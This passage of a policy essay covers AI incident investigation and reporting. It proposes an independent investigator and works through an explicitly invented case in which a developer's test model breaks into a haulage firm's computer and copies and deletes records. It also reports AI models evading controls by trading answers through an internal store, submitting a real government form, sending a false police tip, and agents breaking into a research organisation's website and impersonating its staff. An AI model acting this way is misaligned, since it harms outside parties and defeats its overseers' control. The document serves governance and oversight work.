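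The only outsiders known to have examined the Hugging Face break-in did so with OpenAI's consent. Several state attorneys general were interested, but no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts.

Confidentiality is a difficulty for an outside investigator, because transcripts can reveal methods of attack and model details useful to competitors. This justifies restricting what the investigator publishes, but it should still be able to see the material. The NTSB already handles manufacturers' trade secrets.

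The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Few people can investigate an incident involving hundreds of agents, and developers pay them very well. Many of the rest know each other, as METR's disclosure shows. A party system would help, because a developer's engineers could help the board establish the facts while the board's own staff wrote the analysis. But the board would still need some capable staff, or it would have to rely on the company to interpret the evidence.

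The new body could also get in the way of police and intelligence agencies, particularly if nobody knows at first whether an attack came from a runaway test or a foreign government. Under transport law, the NTSB normally has priority over other federal agencies, but it hands over the lead if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, finds that an intentional crime may have caused the accident. An AI law could use the same rule and require both sides to preserve the evidence from the start.

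Delay may be a bigger problem than any of these. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its Tempe report, by which time an AI developer would probably have replaced the model several times. But the board published a preliminary account of the facts about two months after the crash. An AI investigator should aim to publish within a few weeks, and warn other developers sooner if their systems might have the same flaw.

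On balance, there is a good case for an investigator, provided it opens full inquiries into only a narrow set of incidents. If it fully investigated every unauthorised login, it would soon run out of experts. It could reserve them for incidents that caused serious harm, involved a model deceiving its developer, or revealed a weakness that several companies share.

### Minimum terms for a credible inquiry

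Until such a body exists, a developer has to invite its own investigators. After a serious incident, it should agree to at least these terms:

- The investigator decides which dates and questions to cover, and can widen both as evidence appears. The inquiry includes what staff and managers knew, not just what the model did.
- The investigator can see original records, interview employees and contractors without their managers present, and run a secured copy of the model. It also speaks to victims and any officials the company briefed.
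- The developer cannot veto the report. It can redact only categories agreed in advance, and the investigator can state publicly where a redaction affects the conclusions.
- Any delay in publication has a fixed limit, such as 30 days, with extensions only for details of a flaw that somebody is still repairing.
- The investigator has no equity in the developer and doesn't depend on it for income. The report discloses fees, free computing and personal ties.
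- If the developer ends the inquiry early, the investigator is free to announce that and publish what it has found.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic already meets much of this list, especially on publication. METR's August inquiry at OpenAI met much less of it, though OpenAI, to its credit, gave the researchers more data when they asked. Developers may resist the first term most, because an investigator who can follow the evidence may find other incidents, much as preparing for METR's inquiry at Anthropic turned up a fourth break-in.

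A contract can secure all of these terms, but only a statute can keep a report out of a damages suit or make a competitor or testing contractor hand over records. The statute should exclude only the investigator's conclusions from such suits, as the NTSB's does, so that people whose data a model has taken can still use the underlying facts to claim compensation.

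## A reporting procedure for a frontier developer, worked through one incident

The following incident and both companies in it are invented. Fellmark, a frontier developer, is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability on a network that is supposed to be offline, but an error leaves a connection open. On Monday 3 April 2028, the model gets into a computer belonging to Brindle Freight, a haulage company, and copies delivery records. A monitor raises an alert that night, and the engineer on call closes it as a false alarm. Three weeks later, at 10 a.m. on 24 April, a contractor reviewing old logs notices an address that doesn't belong to the test.

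The incident is set in 2028 because the reporting duties in New York and Illinois will have begun by then. The example otherwise assumes the rules are the same as in late 2026.

### Four severity levels

Fellmark rates an incident by what happened, because it may not learn the cause for weeks. Two of the examples in its scale are real. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that used an internal OpenAI software store as a message board. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it.

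| Level | Criterion | Example | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A safeguard was missing, or a model tried something forbidden and failed | Staff find that a test network is online before any model has used it | Safety officer; quarterly count to authorities |
| 2 | A model got past a control or hid its actions, but affected nobody outside the developer | Models trade answers through an internal software store | Safety officer the same day; separate entry in the quarterly report |
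| 3 | A model entered or acted on an outsider's system without permission, or someone stole a model's weights | A model files 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website | Affected party the same day; authorities within five days |
| 4 | People are in danger, an attack may still be under way, or serious harm has occurred | An agent interferes with a hospital's computers | Affected party at once; authorities within 24 hours |

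Level 2 is close to what the US government calls a "control incident". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) uses the term for cases where an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and thereby compromises its operator's controls. Hoefer points out that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

### Who does what

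The safety officer on duty leads the response at first and hands over to a senior executive if the incident reaches level 3 or 4. A record keeper maintains one list of known facts and another of everyone outside the company who has received them.

An engineer and a lawyer sign each report, and either can stop it from going out. A board member chosen in advance gets every notice when the authorities do, and can read the record at any time.

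Fellmark also needs someone outside the product line, such as the head of internal audit, who can raise the severity level, call the board member or notify an authority without anyone's permission. The safety officer can't do this job, because the officer may be leading the response that needs challenging.

Under the procedure that OpenAI announced in September 2026, employees who are overruled about disclosing an incident can go to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin. That would help when a middle manager blocks disclosure, but it would have helped less at Cruise, where senior leaders themselves decided not to change the press statement.

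### From hour 0 to day 30

| When | What Fellmark does | Its own deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The contractor declares an incident. Fellmark stops all automatic deletion of logs and pauses similar tests. | At once |
| Hour 1 (**decision 1**) | The lead rates the incident level 4, because nobody knows whether the model left anything running at Brindle Freight, and immediately phones the company to warn it. | At once |
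| Hour 3 | The lead follows up the call by sending Brindle Freight the times, the account the model used and a list of the copied files. | Same day |
| Hours 4 to 20 | Interviewers question the contractor, the test team and the engineer who closed the alert. Brindle Freight changes its passwords and finds nothing still running. The lead lowers the rating to level 3 in writing. | Within a day |
| Hour 22 (**decision 2**) | The engineer and the lawyer sign the first notice. It goes to every authority, the board member and Brindle Freight. | 24 hours |
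| Day 5 | Fellmark sends its first written report. | Five days |
| Day 9 (**decision 3**) | An engineer finds that the model also deleted 212 records. Fellmark phones Brindle Freight within the hour and sends everyone else a correction. | One day |
| Day 14 | Fellmark publishes an account of the incident. | Two weeks |
| Day 30 | Fellmark sends and publishes its final report. | 30 days |

Brindle Freight hears before the regulators do because it can use the information immediately. Hoefer describes another Anthropic incident, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, as happened at Fellmark, so a fast response after discovery doesn't excuse a slow log review.

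The first notice has to meet several legal clocks, most of which may not apply:

| Authority | Clock | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| California's emergency office, Cal OES | 15 days from discovery of a critical safety incident | 9 May |
| New York's AI office | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | No date unless Fellmark makes that determination |
| Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | 27 April, if that belief existed at hour 0 |
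| EU AI Office | Five days from awareness, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 29 April |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | None |

Fellmark probably doesn't have to notify the three states, since nobody was hurt and nothing suggests that the model deceived its developer. It notifies them anyway, but leaves out the method of entry in case the notice becomes public. The EU's rules may not cover an internal test either, but OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process for this.

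For the report on day 5, Fellmark can adapt the template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The template has separate fields for when an incident started, when someone detected it and when it ended, and the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. The reporter also describes what the system did, without causal explanations, and gives suspected causes in a later field.

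The final report covers the cause, the closed alert, the three-week delay, and how many other test runs Fellmark has searched for similar incidents. Testing should resume only after someone has checked that the repaired network is offline, as the federal agencies also recommend. If the investigation isn't finished by day 30, Fellmark should send what it has and give a date for the rest.

### The first notice

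Fellmark's notice takes about 100 words:

> On 3 April 2028 an AI model that Fellmark was testing entered a computer system belonging to Brindle Freight and copied customer delivery records. Our monitoring raised an alert that night, which an engineer closed as a false alarm. We discovered the intrusion on 24 April and told Brindle Freight the same day. The test network should have been offline, but a configuration error left it connected. We know that the model no longer has access, and we estimate that it copied 4,000 records. We do not know whether it changed or deleted anything, or entered other companies' systems. We have stopped all similar tests and will report again by 29 April.

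### Three chances to repeat Cruise's mistakes

Decision 1 is the severity rating. Fellmark's lead has to start from the worst plausible case, and can lower the rating only after speaking to someone with direct knowledge, who in this case works at Brindle Freight. Someone will suggest level 1, because the test ended three weeks ago, nobody has complained, and a network error seems like a matter for the network team. Cruise's incident team similarly rated its crash as a minor collision while the pedestrian was trapped under the car. If the lead starts too low, the head of internal audit can raise the rating without anyone else's approval.

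Decision 2 is what to put in the first notice. Fellmark's signers have to ask which fact the recipients would be angriest to learn from someone else. Here it is probably the closed alert, because Fellmark could have caught the intrusion the same night. The engineer's interview is already in the record, so the signers can't say they didn't know. A nervous company might instead write that "a connectivity issue resulted in unintended external access" and attach the complete log. The alert would be somewhere in thousands of lines, and Fellmark could later claim that it had disclosed it. Cruise relied on its video in much the same way.

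Fellmark faces decision 3 when it learns that records were deleted. Waiting for the final report, due in three weeks, would leave the authorities with an outdated account, much as Cruise did when it told NHTSA in its second report that there were no updates. Waiting would be easy to defend, because Fellmark's earlier reports listed deletion as unknown and so contained nothing false. But under Fellmark's rule, any fact that turns an "unknown" into bad news counts as a correction. The record keeper sends the correction within a day to everyone on the recipient list: "We have reported that we did not know whether the model deleted anything. We now know that it deleted 212 records."

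These rules would not stop a lead, two signers and a board member who all agreed to hide something. They are better at catching the more ordinary failures at Cruise, where people didn't know a fact, assumed someone else had passed it on, or found a narrow reading of the form.

### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It published the brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* on 12 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. The Forum argues that people confuse the three activities in the title. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of lessons. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event. Incident response is containing that event and recovering from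 it.

Fellmark's timetable mostly separates these activities. The lead's team contains the incident, the signers report it, and other developers get the lessons once Brindle Freight is safe. The Forum also sensibly advises developers to prepare playbooks, test their escalation procedures and get to know outside helpers in advance.

The disagreement over deadlines is smaller than it looks. The Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if developers are expected to have already analysed the root cause. Fellmark's notice doesn't explain the model's behaviour, so a 24-hour deadline is realistic. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, similarly suggest a prompt first report for severe incidents, which the company can amend later.

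Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They compared the reporting systems by goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

They found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes. This is awkward for Fellmark, whose notice goes to some authorities that can punish it and some that can't. That is reasonable for a break-in, where there is a victim. For level 1 and 2 incidents, a regulator could receive the quarterly figures while a body without enforcement powers, such as NIST, received the details.

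### Mandatory or voluntary reports

The Forum wants mandatory reports only for narrowly defined incidents and prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It argues that broader duties would produce so many reports that important ones would be overlooked, and would make companies less willing to share early warnings. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, wants the mandatory rules to cover near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Forum's members would have to obey any mandatory rules, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow, but their argument about volume could still be right.

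Developers can learn a lot from near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 percent did major harm. Voluntary reporting has worked well in aviation, where NASA's system has received more than two million reports. But when the railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI looks more like rail, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. It recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

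Requiring companies to report incidents seems to change their behaviour as well as produce information. Wei and Heim cite research on American data breach laws, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by about 13 percent in states that closed this loophole.

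The Forum is right that definitions must be precise. Wei and Heim describe carmakers exploiting vague rules to avoid giving NHTSA documents about defects. But a precise rule can also cover incidents that did no harm, for example by including any unauthorised entry into an outsider's computer. On balance, developers should have to report each level 3 or 4 incident individually, but only a count of level 1 and 2 incidents, with the details voluntary.

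Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes an alternative. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the model is safe to release. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. This would cover many near misses without a long legal definition. But the developer could word the claims so that little would ever contradict them. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would miss Fellmark's break-in and most of the 2026 break-ins.

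### Sharing lessons with rivals

Another developer may have the same network error, particularly if both use the same testing contractor. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models' safeguards, threats to the models and dangerous capabilities. A firewall mistake doesn't clearly fit any of these three categories, although the model's hacking might count as a dangerous capability. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports that the sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no examples.

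*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that commercially sensitive details about how models are built should go to governments alone. Other safety information would go only to developers who contribute their own, which rewards participation. But the next victim of a shared flaw would be a company like Brindle Freight, which has no say in whether a developer joins. Fellmark should therefore warn every developer that may have the same fault, and ask for information in return only when it shares detailed research.

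The Forum also doesn't want sharing information to trigger a duty to report, since companies would otherwise tell each other less. That makes sense for an early hunch about a new weakness, but it would be a bad rule for a break-in, because a developer could then tell its competitors what had happened without telling the regulator.

The group of recipients may grow. The Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership (*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, so that lessons would not stay in one country or company (AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026)).

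### How much to publish

OpenAI's September procedure sets unusually specific deadlines. It gives OpenAI six business days to disclose cases that are ready and 12 to disclose those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice, but full disclosure is still most likely to be delayed for incidents with victims. Fellmark's 14 days fall just within the 12-business-day limit and give Brindle Freight time to tell its own customers first.

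*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, recommends different levels of detail for the public, courts, and researchers trying to reproduce a failure. To protect privacy, it would generally replace narrative text with broad categories. Companies that fear exposing trade secrets may also report less. But in the Cruise crash, a category such as "pedestrian struck, serious injury" would have been accurate while leaving out the central fact, that the car dragged the pedestrian. Fellmark's public account therefore includes a short narrative as well as categories. It omits the method of entry and names Brindle Freight only with Brindle's consent.

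The strongest reason to publish less is legal risk. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report what a company knew and when. Wei and Heim cite evidence that companies worried about lawsuits keep fewer records, which would weaken the investigation. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours for early and candid reports, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses. Such protection is easy to justify for level 1 and 2 incidents, which have no outside victim. At level 3 it should reduce a regulator's fine but not Brindle Freight's right to compensation.

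### What a small developer can leave out

A company of 15 people can't staff this procedure and doesn't need to. It could use two severity levels, depending on whether a model affected anyone outside the company. One person can be both the lead and the engineer who signs, an outside lawyer can be on call, and an adviser can take the board member's place. One dated document, updated as facts emerge, can serve as the notice, the report and the public account. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company bears reporting costs only when an incident happens, and that regulators can match the paperwork to its severity.

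A small developer still has to freeze its logs, tell the affected party the same day and correct its mistakes. It also needs a deputy for every role. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes an October 2026 test in which Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation firm, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice got back to the real one. Nobody was harmed. A gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave contributed to the problem.

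Trajectory and Epoch both published accounts in November, although no regulator had required them to. Epoch proposed that evaluators should, at minimum, get consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards. A small company could adopt these standards with few changes.

Exempting small organisations altogether would be a mistake, because serious incidents may start with someone who has never trained a frontier model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a University of Toronto demonstration that freely available models can power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next.

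### Testing the procedure with a drill

West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that plans and checklists are not enough, and that government agencies should hold realistic exercises to expose blind spots before an attack. Cruise had a playbook, but its staff abandoned it on the night of the incident.

Fellmark could run an unannounced drill twice a year. A small team would plant records of a fictional break-in among real test logs, then time how long the normal review took to find them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. Some drills should therefore start with a phone call from a pretend victim to the company's public number.

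The organisers should give participants different facts. One contractor would know that the model had deleted records, and an engineer on another shift would know about the closed alert. The usual lead would be unreachable. Someone playing a regulator would attend the briefing and ask only vague questions, so that staff had to volunteer the worst fact. The organisers would introduce a new fact after the first report, when staff were ready to stop.

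The results should be measurable:

- how long it took to stop the deletion of logs, and to reach a person at the affected company
- whether the first notice included both of the hidden facts
- whether the correction reached everyone who had received the notice
- whether the contractor could declare an incident without asking permission

An outside evaluator should score the drill, because a company that writes its own test will tend to pass it. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues for shared exercise criteria in cybersecurity. If AI developers also used shared criteria, a regulator could compare their results.

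Drills take staff time, and they may also lead people to assume that a strange log entry is only another exercise. Fellmark's staff should treat every incident as real until the lead tells them otherwise, and the drill's organisers should intercept any notice before it reaches a real authority.
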